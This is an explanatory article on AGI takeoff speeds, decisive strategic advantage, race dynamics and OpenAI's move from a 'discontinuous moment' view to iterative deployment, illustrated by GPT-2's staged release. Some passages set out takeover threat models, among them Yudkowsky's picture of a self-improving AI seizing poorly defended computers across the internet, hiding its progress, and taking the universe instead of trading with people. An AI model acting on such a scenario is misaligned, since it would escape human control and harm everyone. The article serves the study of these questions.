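# Single-moment AGI assumptions and the gradual release of language models in AI governance

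## What "sudden" and "gradual" mean for AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Early writing on how to handle it often treated its arrival as a single event, in which one project would build the first such system and that project, or whoever oversaw it, would then hold great power. In the same years, companies, investors and advocates of new international bodies drew up charters, contracts and proposals, some of which depend on such a moment. Meanwhile, AI reached the public as a long series of language models, programs that learn from text to predict and produce more of it, built by many developers. Whether the old designs suit this technology depends partly on what people mean when they call its progress sudden or gradual, and they have meant several things.

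### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Definitions of AGI differ enough to change its arrival date by years. Google DeepMind plans its safety work around "Exceptional AGI", which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) defines as a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Surveys of AI researchers have used a stricter standard, under which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. DeepMind's definition leaves out cost and physical work, so a system could meet it long before any system met the survey standard.

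Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats human-level AGI and superintelligence as points on one continuum of machine intelligence. If this is right, people have to choose which point counts as AGI, and the technology need not change abruptly there.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, classified takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, summarizes his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days).

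The speed mattered to Bostrom because it might give a leader a "decisive strategic advantage", his term for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. How much is sufficient depends on the state of the world. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have dominated the world of the year 1000 might no longer be enough.

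A decisive advantage is hard to achieve. The AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget in the online discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading group on Bostrom's book. If the team became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a 10,000-fold gain would leave it with a modest fraction of world output. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a change, he saw little reason to think AI was exceptional.

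An actor with such an advantage could use it to set up a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that no rival could threaten, and a self-enforcing moral code that everyone had adopted would all qualify. A singleton therefore does not have to come from a few people seizing power. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) notes that someone could oppose the capture of the future by a small group and still want a singleton.

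### Speed and continuity

Bostrom's three categories classify takeoffs by how long they take, which is separate from whether they are continuous. A takeoff is continuous if it follows the trend extrapolated from earlier data, and discontinuous if it jumps well above that trend. One way to measure a jump is by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate.

A takeoff's continuity and duration can combine in any way. A field might leap forty years ahead in an afternoon and then progress slowly for decades, which would be a discontinuous takeoff of long duration. It might also progress smoothly from human level to superintelligence in eight months. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares the smooth but rapid case to the face of Mount Everest, which rises without sudden jumps but is still dangerously steep. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom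 Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. People had been calling this sort of forecast "slow takeoff", though it is moderate on Bostrom's time scale.

Much of that usage goes back to Christiano, who argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that someone will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI itself, and that the worse version will already transform the world. To make the claim testable, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, a more familiar rate for the world economy, doubling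 takes about 23 years. A "slow" takeoff on this definition therefore includes growth roughly six times as fast as usual, followed by even faster growth.

The definition is useful because statisticians could check afterwards whether it had been met. But output may lag behind technology, and an AI system could upset the military balance before its effects appeared in growth figures. The test also gives no clear result if world output never doubles within a single year.

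The term "slow takeoff" has itself caused confusion. Raemon, a writer on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, long took "slow" to refer to calendar time, as most people would (*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, 2024). Raemon weakly expected a smooth takeoff to be faster on average, because AI systems would contribute to AI research from early on and each gain would feed the next. A sharp takeoff, by contrast, suggests that nobody seriously applied AI to AI development until near the end. Raemon also feared that policymakers who heard "slow" would plan for time they did not have.

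The word "continuous" can also mislead. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says it now expects a continuous process instead of a discontinuous moment. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a single-author essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets this beside another of the company's forecasts, that within a few years AI will begin to change the world by more than the world has changed since the 1500s. Both statements can be true, but the second removes most of the reassurance a casual reader would find in the first, because being able to predict an upheaval does not make it manageable.

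### Continuity relative to inputs

Google DeepMind has given the fullest statement of a continuity assumption by a major developer. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will scale fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps. They explicitly do not assume that progress will be smooth relative to calendar time.

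The laboratory needs the assumption because its safety method is empirical. If each generation of models is only somewhat more capable than the last, engineers can test their safeguards, find the ones that rest on a mistake, and prepare for the next few steps instead of for arbitrarily powerful systems. The method can tolerate some surprises, as long as they are not too large (no leap from complete inability to reliable performance), too frequent, or too general. A system that suddenly improves at one narrow skill is still limited by its other weaknesses.

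The evidence for the assumption is decent but limited, as Shah and colleagues concede. They cite a historical search by Grace and colleagues, who found several technological jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress on some measure but judged the base rate for such a jump in AI to be relatively low. They also cite Owen's 2024 finding that scores on broad benchmarks can be predicted to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computing power. That is accurate enough to rule out a leap from nothing to mastery, but a 20-point error could easily decide whether a model passes or fails a test for a dangerous skill. Progress on individual tasks is less smooth. Shah and colleagues found a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90 percent accuracy in one step, including GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems, though they note that the step involved more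 than ten times the training computation. If a new paradigm replaced current methods, they would have to reconsider their approach.

The phrase "relative to inputs" does a lot of work here, because AI systems can themselves become an input. Shah and colleagues illustrate the feedback with a model from the economics of growth. Let $A$ stand for the efficiency of AI software and $c$ for a fixed stock of computing power, and suppose that AI does all the research. Then

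$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \lambda - \beta + 1$$

where $\theta$ is a constant, $\lambda$ measures how far extra research effort raises output, and $\beta$ how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If $\lambda$ equals $\beta$, software efficiency doubles at regular intervals. If $\lambda$ is larger, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and growth runs away, though the curve has no break anywhere before it does. The data do not settle which case holds. For computer chess, where they are best, Erdil and colleagues estimated the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which points towards slowing growth. Their median estimates in other fields of software came out above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments consume, which makes it too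 optimistic about growth, and holds total computing power fixed, which makes it too cautious.

If the runaway case happened, progress could look sudden when measured in months but still be on trend when measured by research effort. Shah and colleagues accept this and conclude that safety work would need AI assistance to keep up. A laboratory might manage that, but this kind of continuity gives much less protection to a parliament, whose procedures are tied to calendar time.

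The problem can arise without runaway growth. If the length of task that a system can finish on its own doubles every seven months, it grows about 3.3-fold in a year and 11-fold in two. If it doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold in a year and 64-fold in two. Suppose that a law takes two years from first draft to entry into force, and that its drafters had in mind systems able to complete one-hour tasks. By the time the law takes effect, systems can complete eleven-hour tasks at the slower rate and sixty-four-hour tasks, or eight full working days, at the faster rate. Drafters who knew the trend could have allowed for either. But if they planned for a doubling every seven months and it happened every four, their estimate would be too low by a factor of about six, even though growth was continuous throughout.

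The same arithmetic applies to decisive advantage. A developer with a six-month lead is 1.8 times ahead of its nearest rival if the ability doubles every seven months, and 2.8 times ahead if it doubles every four. If it doubled every two weeks, the same lead would put the developer some 8,000 times ahead. Speed alone can turn an ordinary lead into an enormous one, unless the follower catches up by copying or theft. Whether a smaller lead could be enough is contested. Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical analogies in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that it could, but later added a note that the original argument contained a big mistake.

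### Capability, release and effect on society

A developer makes a language model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network predicts what comes next in a vast body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce its errors. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The developer also tests the model. Shah and colleagues describe task suites that stand in for dangerous abilities, with scores at which safeguards become necessary, and "red teams" that try to break those safeguards, sometimes with full knowledge of how they work. Meanwhile, the company's own staff may use the model for programming and research. This internal deployment can begin well before any customer sees the system. The company may release the model through an app or a paid interface, where it can monitor use and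 limit a risky ability to vetted customers. Or it may publish the parameters, making the model "open-weight", so that anyone with the hardware can run or modify it. After release, users often discover abilities that the developer missed.

An AI system's capabilities, release and effect on society need not all be gradual or all be sudden. A developer whose systems improve a little every month may keep several versions to itself and then publish the latest, so the public sees a sudden jump in ability. A model already in wide use can also become more capable suddenly if someone outside the company discovers a new way of prompting or equipping it. Shah and colleagues consider this potentially destabilising because users everywhere would gain abilities that had never passed a safety test.

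AI's effects on society can arrive faster or slower than its abilities improve. If a job has ten steps and one failure spoils the whole, a system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes the job on about 35 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it finishes on about 90 percent. A modest, continuous gain in reliability can therefore make a system that was only a curiosity useful enough for an employer to pay for. But habit and organisation slow adoption. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in 2026 that he suspected AI able to do most or all jobs would exist in much less than five years, but he allowed one to five years for that ability to spread into white-collar roles.

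Some disputes about takeoff are about which of these to track. Christiano's test measures an effect, world output, while DeepMind's assumption concerns capability. If AI improved smoothly but the economy barely responded until late, DeepMind's assumption could hold even though Christiano's test failed. The distinction can also affect advice. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asked when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. For many of the settings in his models, the best course was to move quickly to AGI capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. Such a pause would delay release, but the developer could still use the finished system to help build the next one unless the pause also covered internal deployment.

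## The early case that one moment would decide everything

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known early form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

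People who quote the passage often drop the proviso and tend to overlook how eager Good was. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so in the twentieth century. The later argument that one project might take control of the world, and that institutions had to prepare for this, came mostly from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

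### A machine that improves its own design

In an earlier essay, Good (1962) supposed that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, but one with the baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than that. Bostrom argued similarly in *Superintelligence* that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein looks large to people but is probably small on any wider scale of intelligence. If so, a system might cross the whole human range soon after entering it.

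Yudkowsky added an argument about feedback. He made it in a 2008 exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected as a book. "Foom" was their word for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities. In one of the posts, *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compared an investor who spends the interest on a bond with one who reinvests it. The first gains a fixed amount each year, so wealth grows as $y = mt$. The second follows

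$$\frac{dy}{dt} = my, \qquad y = e^{mt}$$

and grows exponentially. Human brains had improved technology for millennia without redesigning themselves, which made them like the first investor. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thought would be like the second. Yudkowsky expected the process either to fizzle out, as each improvement failed to yield the next, or to explode. A gentle takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

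He thought the middle case unlikely partly because of scale. A processor running at two billion steps a second takes about $10^{15}$ steps in a week and $10^{19}$ in a century, and he argued in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) that everything people would call gradual falls in that narrow window. But a commenter on *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that $m$ can take any value, and that nothing in the equation separates fast growth from slow. This objection seems right. The window is narrow only if all orders of magnitude are about equally likely beforehand, but the people who do AI research, the experiments they run and the factories that make their chips tie it to human timescales.

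Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a jump. He thought an AI that was improving too slowly to matter might seize poorly defended computers across the internet, or rent them. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it improve only ten times faster, every later improvement would also run on the added computers. He expected another jump when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's textbooks. Because so many bottlenecks and windfalls were possible, he did not think anyone could predict mathematically how an AI's improvement would unfold.

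Bostrom put the same dispute into a simple ratio in 2014. The rate at which a system's intelligence $I$ improves equals the effort applied to improving it, which he called optimization power, divided by how strongly the system resists improvement, which he called recalcitrance:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

At first people supply the effort. After a "crossover" the system supplies most of it, so $O$ rises with $I$. If $O = cI$ and $R$ stays at a constant $k$, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also falls as the system gets smarter, say $R = k/I$, then

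$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{c}{k}I^2, \qquad I(t) = \frac{k}{c\,(T-t)}$$

and the curve heads for infinity at a finite date $T$. Physical limits would stop it before then, but perhaps well above human level. If recalcitrance rises fast enough, there is no explosion at all.

Almost everything therefore depends on recalcitrance, which nobody had measured. Bostrom expected it to be fairly low and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not rule out a slow one. Grace, who led the online reading group on the book, set out the chapter's reasoning formally in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) and said she did not think it held. Stocks of spare hardware and data, which can give only a one-time boost, were supposed to make progress easy, but one reader in the same discussion thought AI had probably already used them up.

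### From a lead to lasting control

A runaway improvement would decide little if several projects went through one at the same time. Bostrom looked at earlier technology races, such as those for the atomic bomb and the satellite, and found that the runner-up was usually months or a few years behind. So if a takeoff lasted days, the leader would probably finish before anyone else began. Many projects would go through a takeoff at the same time if it lasted decades, and either outcome would be possible in a moderate one.

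The gap can open without a discontinuity. Suppose that two projects follow the accelerating curve above, one of them six months behind. Five years before the leader reaches $T$, it is only 1.1 times as capable as its rival. Six months before, it is twice as capable, and two weeks before, about 14 times, though its lead is still six months. On an ordinary exponential curve, the ratio between the two would stay constant. The argument therefore depends on whether growth accelerates and whether the follower can catch up.

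In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technological landscape. On a smooth landscape, nobody takes everything, even if rivals share none of their discoveries. On a somewhat steep one, a participant that hoards its discoveries can pull ahead and dominate, but sharing prevents this. On a landscape with cliffs, someone will eventually make a discovery that lets them take over the world, however much everyone has shared before then. He placed nanotechnology in the second category and AI in the third.

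Bostrom allowed that a human organisation able to take over the world might hold back, because its members disagreed, feared the risk or already had most of what they wanted. The United States, for example, had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not use it to conquer the world. Bostrom thought these restraints would bind an AI less. Yudkowsky illustrated the choice with invented numbers. If an AI indifferent to people could get 10 units of what it valued by trading with them and 1,000 by taking the universe, it would take the universe.

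After that, recovery would be hard. A singleton could block any rival that might correct it, and Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to lock in its values once it could guarantee that they would survive further rewrites. He did not think this required an explosion as short as a week, and wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that the argument would still hold if it lasted two years. He and Hanson disagreed about secrecy, which the equations do not model. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

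### The institutions that the argument suggested

If the winner takes everything, rivals have a reason to skimp on safety. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team chooses how much of its ability to give up for safety, and the team with the most left over wins. If abilities are public and every team considers losing as bad as a catastrophe, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead. With abilities of 0.8 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which in the model means an 80 percent chance of disaster. Adding teams raises the risk because it tends to narrow the gap between the best two. If abilities are spread evenly at random, that gap averages a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

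Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness applied the same reasoning to publication. He thought the short-term effects of openness were mostly good, and favoured openness about safety methods and goals. But sharing source code and scientific results could make the race to develop advanced AI so close that no team could win if it used a safety method that slowed it down. The paper gave a reason to tolerate a large lead, if the leader would use it to slow down.

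Because this required so much trust in a leader, the leader's values mattered. Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether he worried more about the people running a project or about what they built. Yudkowsky said the second "without the tiniest trace of hesitation". He did not want well-meaning programmers to install their own politics. His preferred design, coherent extrapolated volition, would derive the AI's goals from what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Outsiders would not have to trust the programmers' opinions, but they would still have to trust their competence, because Yudkowsky thought a single mistake could be fatal.

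Bostrom also wanted collaboration. It would reduce haste, leave more room for safety work, lower the risk of violent conflict and spread the benefits. It did not have to mean a giant laboratory. He imagined a project sponsored by all of humanity, perhaps through the United Nations General Assembly, that employed a single scientist. The point was to give many people a say over the project's goals, which is compatible with keeping few hands on the machine. Shulman, who contributed to the 2008 debate, expected states to intervene less politely. He doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would fail to nationalise a firm on the verge of such power. (He was discussing software copies of human brains, but the logic carries over.)

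The argument for promising in advance to share the gains is that everyone has a selfish reason to agree while nobody knows who will win. Bostrom observed that most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. Once a favourite emerges, it has less reason to sign. Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He also suggested that firms could promise to give away profits above a very high threshold, an idea that others later developed as the Windfall Clause. Yudkowsky also listed binding agreements to share the proceeds among the things that would leave competitors less unequal afterwards.

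Together, these ideas seem to call for an authority prepared to oversee or take over the decisive project at the critical time. But Bostrom worried that a formal collaboration might speed up AI if it came too early, and for the time being he preferred to promote a moral norm.

### Hanson, Christiano and Garfinkel

Hanson thought the scenario gave far too much credit to a single team. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team deliberately set out to do this, and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it then lost most of its funding and dispersed in the early 1970s, and it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of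 builders and users.

Hanson expected AI to develop in the same way, with many firms sharing standards and trading improvements. Yudkowsky replied that AI systems with different designs would have trouble exchanging what they had learned, since each would in effect store its thoughts in its own language. Hanson answered that new technologies always start out in a confusing variety of forms and then converge, and he called it "pure fantasy" that raw data fed into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Language models count against this last remark, because they acquire most of their abilities from raw text. But they need a vast amount of human writing, and rival developers use broadly similar designs, much as Hanson expected.

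Hanson was only partly a gradualist. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents him as expecting gradual change over decades or centuries, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. But he also held that economic growth had sped up in three abrupt jumps over human history, and he expected the next acceleration to be abrupt too, but worldwide. He reasoned that farming and industry had spread because information leaked, and that AI's gains would also spread unless AI was unusually hard to copy. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he called it "quite unlikely" that one team could find an innovation that took it from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks.

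Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about whether progress would be concentrated in one place. Hanson had listed factors that determine how far the leading competitor gets ahead of the rest, including leaks, shared standards and dependence on suppliers. Yudkowsky agreed with all of them but gave most weight to another factor, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. Outsiders can study this dispute empirically by observing how quickly rivals copy each other and how much a laboratory's own systems speed up its research.

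Hanson also worried about how the argument would affect people who believed it. A group that expects a winner-take-all contest may stop sharing, suppress internal dissent and prepare to fight, which forces its rivals to do the same. Yudkowsky accepted that such expectations could be self-fulfilling on his middle landscape, but denied that AI belonged there. Hanson's position seems stronger as a guide to policy, because nobody could tell from outside which landscape they were on, and everyone would bear the consequences of a wrong guess.

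Christiano's 2018 essay answered the arguments for a jump one by one. Yudkowsky had cited the small biological difference between chimpanzees and humans as a hint that intelligence might suddenly become far more powerful once the last necessary component was added. Christiano replied that evolution had hardly been selecting chimpanzees for the ability to build technology, whereas AI developers want useful systems at every stage and so are unlikely to leave such a large, easy improvement unused. He also applied his point about slightly worse versions to self-improvement, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at AI research will already have sped up the field before an excellent one exists. He still took a fast takeoff seriously, and his reply is weaker if an important insight is both hard to find and sudden in its effect.

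Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the classic arguments about AI risk in a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He thought they relied heavily on a picture he called the "brain in a box", in which AI changes the world fairly little until one system suddenly becomes far more capable than people. He found surprisingly little argument for this picture, given how much depended on it. Research involves many tasks, and automating them one after another need not produce a leap. If capable systems arrived step by step, developers would also see some of their failures while the systems were still weak enough to correct. Garfinkel did not conclude that AI was safe or that people should stop working on it. In an earlier talk, he had pointed out that people may not be able to steer a technology just because it is important. Somebody in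 the 1780s who foresaw the industrial revolution would have struggled to say what to do about it.

### How firmly the authors held the view

Bostrom warned in the preface to *Superintelligence* that many of its points were probably wrong. The book also considers outcomes other than one laboratory suddenly building a superintelligence. He treated the size of the leader's advantage as uncertain, gave a whole chapter to worlds with many competing AI systems, and argued that such a world might later turn into a singleton through a second transition or a treaty. But the book's most developed scenarios concern a single superintelligent agent, and these gave readers their clearest picture of what institutions should prepare for.

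The research programme had widened by 2018, when Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led governance work at the Future of Humanity Institute, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*. The agenda treated how fast and how broad progress would be as an open question. Besides a misaligned superintelligence, Dafoe listed three risks that do not require one system to leap past the rest: durable totalitarianism, war between great powers and the erosion of human values through competition. He still included international control and commitments to share the gains, so the agenda accommodated both a sudden leap and more gradual progress, though it did not specify which institutions suited each.

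### Which recommendations need a jump

| Assumption | Institution it suggested | Under fast but continuous progress |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals will cut safety to cross a threshold first | Agreements to slow the race before the threshold | Still useful, but they must cover a succession of systems |
| The winner's values will shape the future | A trustworthy leading project, or an AI with goals drawn from all humanity | One good leader is not enough if several projects stay close |
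| One project will control the decisive system | Pooled or joint development | Can still reduce racing; exclusive control is harder to justify and keep |
| Nobody yet knows who will win | Advance promises to share the gains | Works if payment depends on profits instead of AGI's arrival |
| The critical period will be short and recognisable | A body ready to take charge | Needs powers that already operate before the period begins |

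The recommendation to find a good leader depends most on the assumption that one project will gain a decisive advantage. If five projects remain within a few months of each other, the leader's good values do not protect anyone from the other four, and its restraint may let one of them take the lead. Rules that bind all five then matter more. Smooth acceleration can also produce a decisive advantage, as the two projects on the accelerating curve showed. Ruling out a sudden jump is therefore not enough to dismiss the worry without also showing that growth will not accelerate sharply or that followers will catch up.

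The standby authority is most feasible in the milder versions of the scenario that inspired it, where the case for one dramatic intervention over steady supervision is also weakest. In a takeoff of hours or days, no international body could meet, agree on what was happening and act, so it would need to have done everything beforehand. In a takeoff of months or years it has a chance, provided that its trigger is low enough. Suppose that it needs six months to act and that the relevant ability doubles every four months. The ability will grow 2.8-fold while the body prepares, so it must start when systems reach about 35 percent of the level it is meant to prevent. A sudden jump of more than 2.8-fold would leave it too little time to act.

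Promises to share the gains have a similar problem. Everyone behind Bostrom's veil of ignorance has a reason to sign a contract to share, but a winner with complete world domination could ignore it. Yudkowsky saw that agreements would have to bind in advance, and mentioned source code inspection and continuous monitoring as ways to enforce them. A company whose profits merely become enormous over ten years still answers to courts, tax authorities and shareholders, so the promise is easier to enforce against it than against the all-powerful winner for whom it seemed most necessary.

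## The view that AGI comes as a series of products

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used to view the development of AGI as a "discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The company had given up an assumption behind much of the early planning for AGI. If its later view is right, a governance body that waits for AGI before it acts may never get a clear signal to start, and meanwhile millions of people will be using models it was not designed to supervise.

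### Two policies for two kinds of progress

OpenAI derived a safety policy from each expectation. If a jump is coming, a laboratory can learn little from today's systems about the one that will follow it. The laboratory can only practice, by treating weak models with much more caution than they seem to need, and hope that the habit will be in place when a dangerous one arrives. If progress is continuous, the current system resembles the next one, so the laboratory can release it, watch how people use and abuse it, and correct problems before building its successor. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and concludes that releasing models helps safety if progress is continuous.

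OpenAI had already called the first AGI a point on a continuum in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), and had proposed releasing weaker versions first to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". But in 2023 it mainly argued that a gradual transition would be better than a sudden one and that releasing models would help make it gradual. By 2025 it was treating gradual progress as a fact about the technology. These claims need different evidence, since gradual release does not guarantee gradual progress in capability.

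OpenAI also warned in the 2023 essay that an AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. It expected the final stages to go fast even if the transition began slowly, and it wanted developers to coordinate on slowing down at critical junctures. It still relied on older arrangements, such as its promise to assist other projects in late-stage AGI development and a cap on its shareholders' returns.

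A laboratory that does not know which kind of progress to expect can combine the two policies by publishing a weak version, studying it and holding back stronger versions. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, which it later cited as an example of excessive caution.

### How OpenAI released GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write several coherent paragraphs, but only about half of its attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model, the training code and the dataset, and publish only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

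OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss publication. Some academics thought the company had exaggerated the danger, and others suspected a publicity stunt (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

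In May, OpenAI published the next larger model and called its approach "staged release". It would publish a family of models over time and assess each one's effects between releases. Meanwhile, it shared the two largest versions privately with selected partners in AI and security research. The parameter counts below are corrected. OpenAI had at first mistakenly listed the two smallest models at 117 million and 345 million, according to its *gpt-2* code page.

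| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Evidence OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Samples of the full model's text, and a list of likely misuses |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a model of this ability |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles |
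| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Credibility only slightly above the previous model's, and no strong evidence of misuse |

According to OpenAI, the evidence affected its decisions. The company said in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that the credibility results had made it more cautious, and that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could still change its plan to release the largest one. By November, researchers at Cornell University had compared the sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. Readers gave the May model 6.07, the August model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small gain of 0.19 points between the August and full models as a reason to go ahead with the release.

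But withholding the model was also protecting the public less and less. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and researchers at the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI completed the series with its *GPT-2 1.5B release*, which The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) dates to 5 November. Other developers had published larger language models by then, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, partly to give later developers an example of the whole procedure.

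### Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the 2025 statement but thought it rewrote this history. He had helped write the February announcement and the May update. Nolan quotes him as saying that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He added that none of the caution had rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

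The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI said it feared spam, fake news and impersonation, which do not depend on AGI or a sudden leap. It also expected safety concerns about publication to grow, which sounds more like a forecast of gradual change. In OpenAI's favour, it regarded GPT-2 as practice for riskier models and cited its Charter's prediction that it would publish less in future. It also did not announce the staged plan at the outset. MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that OpenAI "revised its stance" in May. Brundage's account therefore makes the process sound more deliberate than it probably was, but OpenAI could rehearse for more dangerous models without expecting them to arrive suddenly.

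OpenAI's wording also seems to have changed after publication. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a version in which OpenAI wrote that it "didn't release" GPT-2. The statement now reads "initially didn't release", which is more accurate.

Brundage was more worried about the lesson OpenAI would draw. If the company attributes its earlier caution to a mistaken theory of AGI, anyone who wants to delay a future model may have to produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. This worry seems justified. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but nobody knew that in February 2019, and OpenAI spaced out the model's release to find out. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* observes that the newer theory also suits a company that sells access to its models. That does not make the theory wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence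 for continuity from people who do not profit from frequent releases.

### Why declaring AGI might change nothing

OpenAI still treats AGI as a goal. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AGI does not even work as a marker of progress. They contrasted it with the atomic bomb, which they considered a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because an explosion is unmistakable and the weapon affected the war at once. They expected the arrival of AGI to be neither obvious nor immediately important.

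Narayanan and Kapoor first argued that reaching a particular level of capability does not by itself change AI's impact. Their example was o3, an OpenAI model that could search the web and use other software while reasoning. A far more competent system with the same design, if asked to play chess, would download a chess program and beat any human. Such a system might satisfy several definitions of AGI, but it could not acquire new skills from experience without further training, and they expected it to fail badly at many real jobs. An employer told that it had passed a test for AGI would still not know which jobs it could do.

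They also argued that adoption is slow because someone has to turn a model into products, businesses have to retrain staff and reorganise, and governments have to settle the rules. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 percent a year and was remarkable for how long it lasted. As AI makes some tasks cheap, people will also move to tasks that it cannot yet do, so what counts as "most economically valuable work" will keep changing.

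The safety part of the argument relies on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks it is given. Power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people connect it to and permit it to do. A model may be able to write a program that runs a factory, but it has no power over the factory until somebody installs the program. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that no level of capability automatically causes people to lose control.

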